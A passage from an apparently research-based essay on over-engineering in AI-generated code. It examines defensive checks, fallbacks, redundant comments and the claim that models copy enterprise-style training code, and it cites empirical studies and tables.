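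No study has yet followed a single program from unneeded layers at the start to missing functions at the end. The first version of `forge` shows no sign of over-engineering in the printed code, and the evidence for needless early structure is mostly testimony and flawed counts. The evidence for missing functions is stronger, because the repeated branches are visible in the code and SlopCodeBench measured duplication across hundreds of runs.

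The evidence therefore supports the claim that models often put abstractions in the wrong places better than the simpler claim that they over-abstract. The structure they add doesn't reliably match what the program repeats. Counting classes or functions doesn't show this, because adding `read_flags` to `forge` would raise the count and deleting `LoaderFactory` from the CSV program would lower it, yet both changes would shorten the code.

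Telling an agent to avoid new functions would remove the factory, but it would also discourage the agent from writing `read_flags`. Orlanski and colleagues wrote a prompt against common kinds of excess that tells the agent to avoid "trivial wrappers" and "a ton of helper methods" but also to write "no god functions", meaning functions that do nearly everything. The agent still has to decide which warning applies, and a good way to start is to count a function's current uses.

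## Checks and fallbacks for improbable cases

Counting current uses helps decide whether to keep a function, but not whether to keep a check, because a good check on incoming data can go years without firing and still be worth having the first time it does. The decision to keep a check depends on whether the bad case can reach that line and what the program will do if it does. The answers can be opposite for some checks that look almost identical.

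### Four kinds of defensive code

The six-line CSV function has no defensive code at all, and a reviewer might see four kinds added to it.

Validation at a boundary checks data as it enters the program. The file comes from outside, and so does the column name if a user typed it. A misspelled name normally stops the program by itself, because Python raises a `KeyError` on the first row. If the file has a header but no rows, though, the loop never runs and the function returns a total of zero. Two lines after the one that creates the reader close that gap:

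```python
        if column not in (rows.fieldnames or []):
            raise ValueError(f"{path} has no column named {column!r}")
```

A careful engineer keeps this check in any program that receives other people's files, but an analyst who wants one number from one file can leave it out.

A repeated check deep inside trusted code tests something that the program has already settled:

```python
    return sum(v for v in values if isinstance(v, float))
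```

The line before this check converts every value with `float`, which either returns a float or raises an error, so the check always passes. An engineer would delete it because it is clutter and because it could cause a bug later. A payment system, for example, requires exact decimal arithmetic. If someone switches the function to `Decimal`, the check will discard every amount because a `Decimal` is not a `float`, and the function will return zero.

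A fallback that invents a value lets the program carry on with data that nobody supplied:

```python
        values = [float(row[column] or 0) for row in rows]
```

This turns a blank cell into zero, which is correct only if a blank means that nothing was paid. A blank could also mean that the amount hasn't arrived yet, and the file looks the same in both cases. An engineer keeps the fallback only after finding out what a blank means, and records the answer in a comment.

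A catch-all handler, such as the `except Exception` in the fifty-line version, hides the fault and responds the same way to a missing file, a bad cell and a programming mistake in the function itself. It can also make other checks ineffective. If someone adds the column check inside that version's `try` block, the handler catches the new error and returns zero.

The same two keywords are useful at the outer edge of a program. A nightly job that totals two hundred files shouldn't stop because one is damaged:

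```python
totals, failed = {}, []
for path in paths:
    try:
        totals[path] = column_total(path, "amount")
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Could not total %s", path)
        failed.append(path)
```

This handler records the error, adds the file to a list of failures and leaves it out of the totals. An engineer would keep the handler as long as someone reads the list.

An exception handler can also be used in place of a proper fix. To create bloated patches for training data, Luo and colleagues had a model inflate developers' fixes according to a list of known bad habits. These include fixing a problem in the calling code, for example with `try` and `except`, instead of at its source, handling odd cases one at a time, and repeating work that earlier code has already done. They compiled the list from earlier research, and it doesn't show how often agents do these things.

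### How often models add them

The best count comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 sort 530 oversized repairs into five overlapping categories. Broad checks or fallbacks were the most common, at 64.2%. GPT-5.5 had written some of the repairs itself. The researchers also published the shares without those repairs, which lets readers calculate the shares for GPT-5.5's repairs alone.

| Kind of surplus edit | All 530 repairs | GPT-5.5 (213) | Other four models (317) |
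|---|---|---|---|
| Broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | 81% | 53.0% |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | 54% | 69.7% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 42% | 29.7% |
| Added features, such as plot labels | 23.6% | 14% | 30.0% |
| Backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% | 7% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 therefore accounts for much of the headline figure. It wrote 40% of the oversized repairs and added broad checks in about four out of five of them. Among the other four models, rewriting the data flow was more common, though broad checks still appeared in more than half of the repairs. GPT-5.5 unknowingly graded its own work, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the category. The kappa for broad checks in the study's five-model comparison was 0.83, which is close agreement.

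Zhu and colleagues later labelled all 8,195 passing repairs in the same way, which shows where the checks begin to appear.

| Excess | Repairs | Added broad checks | Rewrote data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 13.8% | 2.4% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 34.4% | 11.4% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 67.5% | 66.8% |

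Any added code raises the excess, so both columns were bound to climb. The more interesting difference is in the middle rows. Models add checks to a third of the moderately oversized repairs, but mostly rewrite the data flow only in the largest ones. Between 0.1 and 0.3, added checks are three times as common as rewrites, though more than half of the repairs in that range contain neither. (The bottom row gives 67.5% instead of 64.2% because GPT-5.5 labelled those repairs a second time.)

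Some tasks did call for a check. Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in existing guards in 77 of their 400 tasks by adding, removing or altering a condition, and the right repair was to restore the guard. In one such task, the function needed a small change to a condition to accept text containing numbers. GPT-5.5 made the function accept JSON, strings, lists and single values, added checks for infinite values, and put new labels on the plot.

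Backup resources are rare, but they are the category closest to a fallback that invents a value. The repair to one broken word-counting function was to make the count increase correctly and remove an argument that did nothing. GPT-5.5 also added its own fallback list of stopwords, the common words such as "the" that text programs skip. If the program used that list without anyone noticing, its counts could differ from those on a machine with the usual list.

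Studies of repairs to short functions may overstate how often models write overly defensive code. In Wang and colleagues' study of real projects, language models acting as judges found such code in only 20–30% of the agents' longer patches.

### Most surplus code is not inert

An extra check can change how a program behaves. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, behaviour scripts detected a difference for 89% of the agents' untested pieces of code, such as an exception raised or swallowed on a nearby input. The remaining 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks.

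The split between inert pieces and those that do something depends partly on which model writes the scripts. On a sample of 388 pieces, scripts by GPT-6.1 Sol detected a change in 89%, and those by Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%. Because a few scripts can't try every input, some of the "inert" pieces may also do something. In a control on 112 pieces that the tests did need, the scripts detected a change for every one.

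Developers write inert code too. Of their untested pieces, 16% made no detectable difference, compared with 11% of the agents'. Inert pieces made up about 5% of all the code in the developers' patches and a little under 3% in the agents'. Even if all 428 of the agents' untested pieces that the scripts couldn't cover were inert, the agents' share would only be about the same as the developers'. Guards that do nothing are therefore a poor reason to single out agents. The larger concern is that 45% of the agents' untested pieces changed behaviour that the developers had left alone.

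### A crash prevented and a fault hidden

Developers often fix real bugs by adding a check. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on repairing 200 regression bugs from Java and Python projects. In a regression bug, a change breaks something that used to work. Adding a condition was the second most common ingredient of the developers' own fixes, appearing in 72 of the 200, so a rule against new checks would have ruled out many correct repairs.

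One of the bugs needed the kind of check that models tend to add. Developers of jsoup, a Java library that reads HTML, changed how it stores the attributes of a tag. As a result, a function they hadn't changed, which converts text to lower case, could receive null, Java's marker for a missing value, and fail. From only the test failure and a vague description of the change, GPT-4o guessed that missing values were getting through and fixed the bug by adding a check for null. An engineer could still ask why the function received null, but the check prevented a crash and didn't conceal any wrong data.

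The opposite happened in zip4j, a Java library for ZIP archives. An archive normally stores each file's compressed size before the file's contents. A program that doesn't yet know the size can set a flag and write the size after the contents, in a data descriptor. zip4j's developers added a guard to prevent errors with certain archives, which stopped reading an entry if the size stored before its contents was zero. But in archives that used the flag, a zero there didn't mean that the file was empty. On a test archive with six entries, the library read one and skipped the rest.

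People, not a model, wrote that guard, and it was a reasonable response to a real error. But it replaced a visible error with an archive that seemed to contain only one file. A backup program built on the library could have restored a sixth of someone's files and reported success.

GPT-4o's repair made a different mistake. It correctly worked out that the early exit was skipping valid entries, then deleted the guard altogether. The tests passed, but the code no longer protected against the original read errors. The developers instead narrowed the condition to skip an entry only if it has no data descriptor and is either a folder or has a size of zero. A guard's value depends on how exactly its condition describes the bad case, so the number of checks isn't the only thing that matters.

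Validation at a boundary can fail in the same way. The cron-utils library reads schedules, and one of its formats allows ranges that wrap around, such as from second 20 to second 10 of the next minute. While correcting the handling of years, its developers tightened the checks on several fields, and the library began rejecting these valid schedules. The proper fix removed the strict check from four fields and kept it for the year. None of the techniques that Ho and colleagues first tried found this fix. Users at least got an error, which is easier to trace than a wrong schedule.

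Duplicate checks can also become inconsistent. In overthere, a library for running commands on remote machines, one function escaped special characters and another identified the characters that callers still had to handle. Developers changed the first function to escape the percent sign, but the second still flagged it. Callers then escaped it again and sent the wrong text. The developers fixed this by deleting the redundant check.

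Ho and colleagues also show a model inventing values while repairing something else. A bug in fastjson, a Java library for reading JSON, involved the difference between `int`, which must always hold a number, and `Integer`, which can be null. GPT-4o fixed the faulty code. When it didn't know which change had caused the bug, it also edited a similar block that supplied zeros for missing `int` values, so that the block covered `Integer` as well. The patch passed the tests, and Ho and colleagues call the additions redundant. Judging from the printed patch, they look worse than redundant, because a missing `Integer` would now become zero and a program could no longer tell "no value" from "the value is zero".

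These cases can't show how often guards cause harm, because the collection contains only changes that broke something and leaves out guards that worked without problems.

### Are extra checks cheap insurance?

The usual argument for defensive code is that a check takes only a line or two, which a model writes in a second, while an unhandled case can bring down a service. Some evidence supports this. In 35% of the cases that the Microsoft researchers probed, an untested piece of an agent's code made the program behave as the developers' version did. The tests had missed something that the developers also thought worth handling.

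Insurance has a premium, however, and the line of code is the smallest part of it. A check is worth adding if:

```
chance of the bad case × loss the check prevents
    > cost of reading and maintaining the check
      + chance that it does harm × loss when it does
```

A repeated check inside trusted code has no benefit, so it isn't worth adding, however small it is. When a check stops the program with a clear message, the harm it does is usually limited to rejecting an input that should have been accepted, and someone will complain about that. Fallbacks and catch-all handlers are harder to justify because they can do a lot of harm without anyone noticing when it happens.

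Suppose that without a fallback, each blank cell in the payments file stops the program and someone spends an hour fixing it the next morning. With the fallback, a blank takes no one's time unless it was a real payment, in which case the accounts fail to balance weeks later and the mistake takes forty hours to trace. If one blank in twenty is a real payment, the fallback takes an average of two hours per blank, twice as long as the crash. If one in a hundred is, it takes 24 minutes and is the better choice. The two options break even at one in forty. Neither the model writing the function nor a reviewer who sees only `or 0` has these numbers.

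Agents' own tests are less likely to catch mistakes in surplus code, meaning code that the task didn't need. When the Microsoft researchers planted small bugs in agents' patches, the agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in necessary code but only 31.2% of those in surplus code. A needless guard with a wrong condition is more likely to reach users than a mistake in the main fix. Repairs can also pass the existing tests and still be wrong. In the best setup that Ho and colleagues tried, GPT-4o produced 107 repairs that passed the tests, and only 39 of them were correct.

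Adding more checks also doesn't keep making code safer. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs as training data for smaller models. Two automatic security checkers found problems in 37.4% of the programs that were supposed to be secure. After GPT-4o revised the code using the checkers' reports, the share fell to 12.7%. After three rounds it was 9.4%, but the paper found that the extra rounds produced over-engineered code of lower quality. The reports listed security weaknesses for the model to fix, but didn't flag unnecessary code.

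They then trained StarCoder2, a small open model, on each version of the data. The model trained on code revised once solved 38.9% of a set of ordinary programming problems, and the one trained on code revised three times solved 36.5%. Security problems appeared in 11.4% of the first model's programs and 12.2% of the second's. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the two extra rounds of revision brought no visible benefit.

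The researchers examined failures of models trained to prefer secure code and found that some had added more `try` and `except` blocks, or looked for wrapper functions instead of using simpler library calls. One version, trained with no term to protect general coding ability, had security problems in only 8.0% of its programs, but it solved just 27.4% of the ordinary problems, compared with 33.2% for StarCoder2 before any of this training.

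## Comments and docstrings that restate the code

Unlike an unnecessary check, a comment can't change what a program does. It can only help or mislead people reading the code and, now, the models that later edit it.

### Four kinds of comment

This version of the short CSV function contains one comment of each kind:

```python
def column_total(path, column):
    """Return the total of a numeric column, or 0 if the file has no rows.

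    Raises ValueError if a cell is blank.
    """
    # Now uses DictReader as requested

    # Excel starts its UTF-8 files with an invisible mark. Plain "utf-8"
    # would leave the mark attached to the first column's name.
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8-sig") as f:
        rows = csv.DictReader(f)
        values = [float(row[column]) for row in rows]
    # Return the sum of the values
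    return sum(values)
```

The comment about Excel explains why the code uses `utf-8-sig`. Without the comment, a programmer tidying the code might change this unfamiliar encoding to the usual `utf-8`, and the function would stop finding the first column in files saved from Excel.

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, which Python attaches to the function as its documentation. It states what callers can rely on. A caller could work out from the code that an empty file gives zero, but only the docstring shows that the author intended it. A docstring that reads "Calculate the column total" would only repeat the function's name.

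Some comments, such as "Return the sum of the values", repeat what the next line of code does. Others, such as "Now uses DictReader as requested", are addressed to the person who asked for the change. Later readers never saw that request, and "now" contrasts the code with a version that no longer exists. That information belongs in the commit message, the note that developers store with each change.

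### How much models comment

The proportion of comments in generated code varies widely between models. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 88 models' Python answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Comments made up 0.1% of the tokens written by Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of those written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models solved almost the same share of the problems (81.0% and 81.5%). Comments made up less than 2% of the tokens for nine models and more than 20% for 40.

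Pan and colleagues' study has no human solutions, and comparisons with people are incomplete. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of model-written code, the median human solution has one comment line, though a few have an extreme number. Its prompts told the models to leave out comments, so its model solutions can't be used for the comparison. If comment lines are as long as code lines, a 30-line answer with 20% comments has about six comment lines. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the models in Pan and colleagues' study comment more than the typical person in MultiAIGCD, but the two studies used different problems.

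*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) compared people and models on the same APPS problems. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now old. The researchers concluded only that both groups comment frequently.

Differences between programming languages are even harder to establish. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 91,804 programs by four families of models in C, Go, Java and Python. But their prompts either forbade or required comments, so the programs can't show how much a model comments when the prompt doesn't say whether to.

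### How many of the comments narrate

Pan and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label every comment line from 13 of the models. Summed across their categories, 56% to 91% of a model's comment lines described what the code does, and 4% to 41% gave a reason. More capable models tended to give more reasons, but the trend was not statistically reliable. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-235B each solved about 60% of the problems, but 41% of GPT-5.4 Nano's comment lines gave a reason, compared with 18% of Qwen3-235B's.

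Many descriptive comments are useful. For example, a reader of a contest solution may need to know that `dp[i]` holds the lowest cost of reaching step `i`. The category closest to narration, comments on what a particular line or block does, ranged from 4% of GPT-5.4 Nano's comments to 39% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's.

These last figures aren't reliable. One of the researchers labelled 100 snippets by hand to check the model judge. Kappa was 0.74 for comments that gave a reason but 0.02, about chance agreement, for comments on individual steps. The study therefore shows that models' comments mostly describe the code rather than explain it, but not how many of those descriptions are redundant. It also can't measure comments like "as requested", because each contest problem is a new request with no earlier version to refer to.

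### Clues for detectors

Detectors of model-written code often use comments as a clue. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes one that measures the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. Comments that narrate code often read like commands ("open the file", "return the rows"), which may be why the detector counts verbs. *AICD Bench* (2026) prompts a model to look for template-like phrasing and a summary on every function.

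A detector can exploit any difference in style, so its use of comments as a clue doesn't prove that models comment more. Comments can also mislead it. *Droid* (2025) describes a human-written Java program that a detector labelled as AI, probably because of its spacing and explanatory phrases such as "basically say it is 1-D". The detector also labelled a model's program as human, mainly because it contained a licence notice.

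These errors matter when researchers use detectors to find model-written comments in real projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) sampled comments that detectors had flagged between 2021 and 2025, a period that begins before ChatGPT existed. Its detection thresholds came from comments of at least ten tokens, but many narrating comments, such as "open the file", are shorter.

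### Two figures that look like evidence of over-commenting

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* reports 3.04 documentation violations per model-written solution and 2.31 per human-written one. About 89% of the models' violations came from a single rule, which flags parts of a program that lack a comment. The models' average may contain a data error, since Falcon's figure matches the human one to three decimal places, as do its figures for two other kinds of smell.

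One rule in the category, PMD's Comment Size, flags overlong comments. Model solutions had about 99 violations per 1,000, and human solutions had 39. Both counts are low, but they suggest that the models wrote more overlong comments while also leaving more parts undocumented. The fifty-line CSV program has too many comments and too little documentation, with nineteen comments and no docstring.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* classifies 13% of agents' extra edits as documentation, meaning changes to separate files such as manuals and changelogs. It classifies 5% as comments or formatting, which covers only blocks of changes that alter nothing but comments, docstrings or formatting.

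A narrating comment inside new code counts as part of the code and falls into neither group, so the 5% could be far below the true share of comments in agents' patches. Researchers could get a better figure by having programmers check every comment added in agents' pull requests and mark those that add no information.

### What comments do for people

Experiments on people generally support commenting. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) summarizes three of them. Takang and colleagues found that comments improved comprehension whatever the variables and functions were called. Nurvitadhi and colleagues found that comments on Java methods helped notably, while comments on whole classes had no significant effect. Börstler and Paech found that people rated code as more readable when it had comments, regardless of the comments' quality.

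The last result is a reason for caution, because comments that restate the code can make it seem clearer without making it easier to understand. These comments may also sway the people who rate models' answers. None of the three results separates them from comments that add information.

Comments that restate the code may still help beginners. A comment saying that `csv.DictReader` turns each row into a dictionary keyed by column name could teach something to a student who has never used it, though not to an experienced Python programmer. A model can put that explanation in its reply instead, so that it doesn't stay in code that other people have to maintain.

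Comments can also become false when the code changes. Suppose someone changes the CSV function's last line to return the average instead of the total, but leaves the comment above it. The next reader sees "return the sum of the values" above code that divides, and can't tell which is wrong. A comment that gives a reason can also become outdated, but probably less often. The note about Excel stays true as long as the function has to read Excel's files, even if someone rewrites the code around it.

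*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) used a classifier that flagged 15.05% of human comments as inconsistent with the code they described, but no more than 4% of those written by any of six models. The paper suggests that developers often fail to update comments when they change code.

This comparison favours the models. They wrote their comments from the finished code, before it could change. A comment that paraphrases the code will also score as consistent even if it is useless. The same problem affects another test in the paper, which used each comment as a search query to find its function. The models' comments worked better than people's, but the test favours a close paraphrase over a comment about Excel's invisible mark.

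New comments by models can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kang, Milliken and Yoo checked such comments by running tests and found many of them inaccurate.

Comments that restate the code can also make readers miss useful ones. If the note about Excel were the twentieth comment in the fifty-line program, a reader who had already skipped nineteen redundant ones would probably skip it too.

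### What comments do for the model that writes them

A model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, so a comment might work as a plan for the code that follows. To test this, Pan and colleagues had stronger models solve problems and put 5 to 15 lines of comments at the top of each solution. They then deleted the code, placed the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer and let the weaker model continue.

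Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' pass rates by an average of 17.2 percentage points across 12 pairs of models. The researchers then had a model introduce one error into each set of comments, such as naming the wrong algorithm, while keeping its length and tone. The table shows the results for comments written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Weaker model | No comments supplied | Correct comments | Comments with one error |
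|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

The error removed the gain every time, although it changed an average of only 2.3 lines out of about ten. Comments about a different problem lowered pass rates by 20.8 points. Shuffling the lines of correct comments preserved about two-thirds of the gain, so the comments seem to work more as separate hints than as a chain of steps. The weaker models benefited because a stronger model had already found the solution, an advantage that a model's own comments can't offer.

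Pan and colleagues also gave 14 models nine instructions about commenting and compared the results with each model's usual pass rate. The table shows how many models' pass rates changed by a statistically significant amount.

| Instruction | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| No comments or docstrings | 0 | 4 |
| A few short comments | 0 | 3 |
| Say what each block does | 2 | 3 |
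| Say why each choice was made | 4 | 2 |
| Say both what and why | 2 | 0 |
| Long comments before each major block | 4 | 2 |
| Google-style docstrings and sparse comments | 0 | 3 |
| A plan in comments at the top | 1 | 5 |
| Reasoning in comments throughout | 1 | 2 |

The instruction to say what each block does, which is the closest to a request for narration, raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate from 69.1% to 74.3% but cut Llama 4 Maverick's from 45.3% to 32.6%. Asking for reasons did slightly better, though neither instruction significantly changed most models' pass rates. These results give little support to the idea that narration helps models in general.

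Banning comments can make a model's code less likely to work. In an experiment on contest problems, a ban cut Gemma-4-E4B's pass rate from 53.7% to 39.2% and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 59.6% to 46.1%, though ten of the 14 models showed no significant change. The three models that lost the most usually begin their answers with a block of comments, which suggests that they rely on those comments to work out the solution. The experiment used only one answer per problem and no everyday programming tasks, where the effect could be different. If a model needs its comments, a user can delete the redundant ones afterward without changing what the program does.

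### What comments do for the next model

Comments also influence models that edit the code later. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which comments that gave reasons helped models fix bugs, and comments that didn't match the code led models to write worse tests. They also cite studies in which removing comments improved performance on some tasks.

*Comment Traps* (2025) tested how commented-out code affects AI coding assistants. When the commented-out code contained defects, the assistants wrote more defective code. With the Cursor editor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than half of the generated code was defective. Commented-out code differs from comments that describe code, but the result suggests that a false comment could also lead a model to repeat its mistake.

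The number of comments may matter less than their accuracy. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents working on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories. Hints in comments might have been helping agents navigate the code, so the researchers made the comments in each pair as similar as possible. Agents read a similar number of tokens in both versions before and after the change.

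## The claim that models copy enterprise-style training code

The fifty-line CSV program resembles software from a large company, where many teams share code and a factory or an interface may have dozens of users. The imitation hypothesis says that models write this way because they learned from such code. An engineering manager's essay, techtrenches.dev's *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, puts the general idea in terms of probability. A model reproduces the most probable pattern in its training code, and later training shifts the output but doesn't change what counts as probable. As an explanation of over-engineering, the argument has three premises:

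1. Public code contains a lot of layered, pattern-heavy code, along with tutorials that demonstrate the patterns and boilerplate that frameworks require.
2. Pretraining leads a model to reproduce the common style of its data.
3. That style survives the later stages of training.

If all three hold, models will over-engineer by default. The hypothesis also predicts that models will build more layers in Java, which has a strong tradition of classes and design patterns, than in Python. They should over-engineer straight after pretraining, before anyone trains them on instructions, preferences or tests. Models that learned from similar code should over-engineer to a similar degree.

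### What public code contains

Researchers have profiled training code mostly by counting faults, which gives little information about layers of abstraction. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) selected 4.4 million documented Python functions for training from The Stack, a public collection of six terabytes of code in 30 languages. Semgrep, a tool that detects known faults, flagged 4.98% of these functions. But 582 of the 686 Semgrep rules concern security, and only 16 concern maintainability.

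They also discarded most of the evidence about layers of abstraction when they prepared the data. They took each function out of its file and dropped long functions. They also dropped functions containing only `pass`, Python's placeholder for missing code, which is often all that the methods of an abstract class contain.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, ran SonarQube on CodeSearchNet-Python, a set of about 450,000 functions from GitHub. SonarQube flagged 33,926 cases of high cognitive complexity and 12,967 overlong parameter lists. Both are signs of tangled functions, which usually have too little structure, so these results also don't support the premise that training code is enterprise-style.

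The essay on engineering culture gives a reason to doubt the "enterprise" part of the claim. It says that most of GitHub's 518 million projects are personal, inactive or abandoned, and that the best enterprise code is private. If so, models mostly learned from prototypes and student exercises. However, a count of projects doesn't show how much code each kind contributes. One 500,000-line framework contains ten times as much code as a thousand 50-line scripts.

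Public code therefore plausibly contains a lot of layered code, especially in Java, but none of these sources measures how much. Researchers could measure this by counting the interfaces in The Stack that have only one implementation.

### Does output follow the training data?

There is better evidence that models reproduce what is in their training data. Improta and colleagues trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a set of 4.4 million functions, and another copy on the same set without the functions that Semgrep had flagged. They then had both models write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two models solved almost the same share of separate programming problems (51% and 50%), so the second model didn't get fewer flags by writing less capable code.

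This is the strongest test of the premise because only the training data changed. But it concerns faults such as unsafe database queries, and models might not pick up a habit of adding layers of abstraction in the same way.

The experiment also shows that imitation can't explain all of the model's faults. Maintainability problems made up about 20% of the faults in the training data but 65% of those in the first model's output. One common fault was a useless `if` statement whose two branches contained the same instructions. Improta and colleagues say this is rare in human code, so the model had seldom seen it.

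Xue and colleagues' figures also show differences between model output and the data. They sampled 1,000 descriptions from CodeSearchNet and had three models write a function for each. SonarQube flagged 9 to 12 functions per model for high cognitive complexity, or about 1%, compared with roughly 7.5% in the dataset. The models had only a description to work from and probably wrote simpler functions. But CodeLlama assigned a variable to itself 15 times in 1,000 functions, while the whole dataset contains only 458 such assignments.

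Xue and colleagues then used a model to remove most of the smells from the dataset and trained two other models on the cleaned version. Their output had 79.6% and 83.1% fewer smells than that of the original models, though part of the drop could come from the extra training rather than the cleaning. The cleaning also might not reduce over-engineering, because the paper recommends fixing an overlong parameter list by putting the parameters in a settings class or splitting the function into smaller ones.

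*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* takes the correlation between smells in model and human solutions as a sign that the models' smells come from their training data. But difficult tasks need more branches no matter who writes the code, so the smells would correlate even if models had never seen human code.

Models also follow the code in their prompt. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, gave six models contest problems, either alone or with a working human solution to revise. They scored how closely the words in each answer matched those in the human solution, with 1 as a perfect match. In Python, answers written from scratch scored 0.21 to 0.27 and revised solutions 0.50 to 0.85. The instruction to revise the code guarantees some of that similarity, so the result doesn't show how strongly models follow style alone.

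*How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) tested two small open models on snippets that already contained a smell. Both were likely to produce 10 of the 13 smells studied. The paper suggests that uncurated public code may be the cause but doesn't test this. These results suggest that a model asked to extend layered code will probably add more layers, but they don't explain why a model would add layers when starting from an empty folder.

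### What later training changes

If models learn to over-engineer from public code, base models, which have only been through pretraining, should already do it. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions that their developers had also trained to follow instructions. The models had to fill a gap in a program or complete unfinished code. The researchers sampled 50 failures per model on each test and sorted them by hand. The table shows the share of failures caused by extra or redundant code.

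| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | After instruction training | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap (HumanEval) | 10% | 48% | 42% | 94% |
| Fill a gap (SAFIM, four languages) | 22% | 22% | 10% | 58% |
| Fill a gap (ClassEval) | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Complete a method (ClassEval) | 6% | 48% | 34% | 98% |
| Complete a function (BigCodeBench) | 0% | 6% | 16% | 22% |

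Some excess was present from the start, but the share rose in nine of the ten comparisons. Another measure in the paper also includes successful answers. In the gap-filling tests, about 1% of the DeepSeek base models' answers contained a new function or class definition, compared with 13% to 17% after instruction training.

Neither measure quite captures over-engineering. Chang and colleagues count any unneeded continuation as redundant, and a base model would be expected to keep going, since in most files one function follows another. An instruction-trained model may repeat the whole function around the gap because it was trained to give complete answers. The base models' extra code could therefore be a kind of imitation, but not of enterprise-style abstractions such as factories.

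The study suggests that later training adds further excess, which may not come from public code. One common method, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite simple programming requests into more complex ones to create training examples. Developers also often use stronger models to write the example answers, so a habit could pass from one model to another. Two models that share a habit may have learned it from the same synthetic examples rather than the same GitHub projects.

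Later training can also remove a style. DeepSeek-Coder was pretrained on two trillion tokens, and Semgrep flagged 7.09% of its functions. After Improta and colleagues trained it further with just one pass over the cleaned functions, the share fell to 2.16%. Reinforcement learning can also change length. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that some rewards made answers much longer without making them more accurate.

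A style acquired in pretraining may therefore survive if later training does not counteract it. This is not enough to establish the hypothesis, because developers' choices after pretraining may matter more than the public code.

### Java games and rebuilt programs

*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) tested models in Java, the language where the hypothesis predicts the most layers. Three models wrote versions of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. The researchers ran each model 90 times with each of three prompts, kept only the programs that passed all 19 tests, and compared them with working submissions by postgraduate students, 93 from 2021 and 57 from 2024.

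The models generally wrote fewer classes than the students and used less inheritance. The researchers listed six things in the game that could each have a class, such as the board, a player and a house (one of the small pits). The median 2021 submission had classes for five of them, while the models' programs had classes for two or three. A class for houses appeared in 78% of the 2021 submissions but in at most 19% of any model's programs. The models also put more of the code in a single class.

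Every prompt included a request for standard Java conventions, but the amount of design advice varied. The table shows the median program size.

| Model | No design advice | "Use a clear object-oriented design" | Detailed design advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 class, 108 lines | 2 classes, 132 lines | 4 classes, 159 lines |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 classes, 205 lines | 5 classes, 227 lines | 5 classes, 245 lines |
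| GPT-5.4 | 4 classes, 214 lines | 6 classes, 290 lines | 6 classes, 301 lines |

A model that automatically imitated enterprise Java would be unlikely to put a whole game in one class. Zhang and colleagues call the models' designs oversimplified, but a 108-line game may not need a class for houses. The students were taking a course on maintainable software, so they had a reason to add structure. The study also has no Python version of the game, so it can't directly test the predicted difference between languages.

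*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with larger programs. It gave nine models working programs and their documentation and had them rebuild each program without seeing the source code. The 200 programs came from public projects, mostly in Rust, Go, C and C++, and included SQLite and FFmpeg. Many of these projects are probably in the models' training data, which would have given the models good examples of large, layered code to imitate.

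The models didn't reproduce the structure of the original programs. Among the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15. Only 2% of the attempts had more deeply nested folders than the original. For the four models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, the median number of functions was 10% to 29% of the original's, and the functions were longer on average.

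The gap in length is partly misleading. Some of it reflects missing features, since no attempt passed every test, and many of the models chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C. But missing features don't explain the longer functions. Together with the Java study, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that models routinely copy the layers of large projects.

### Could a model be imitating the wrong project?

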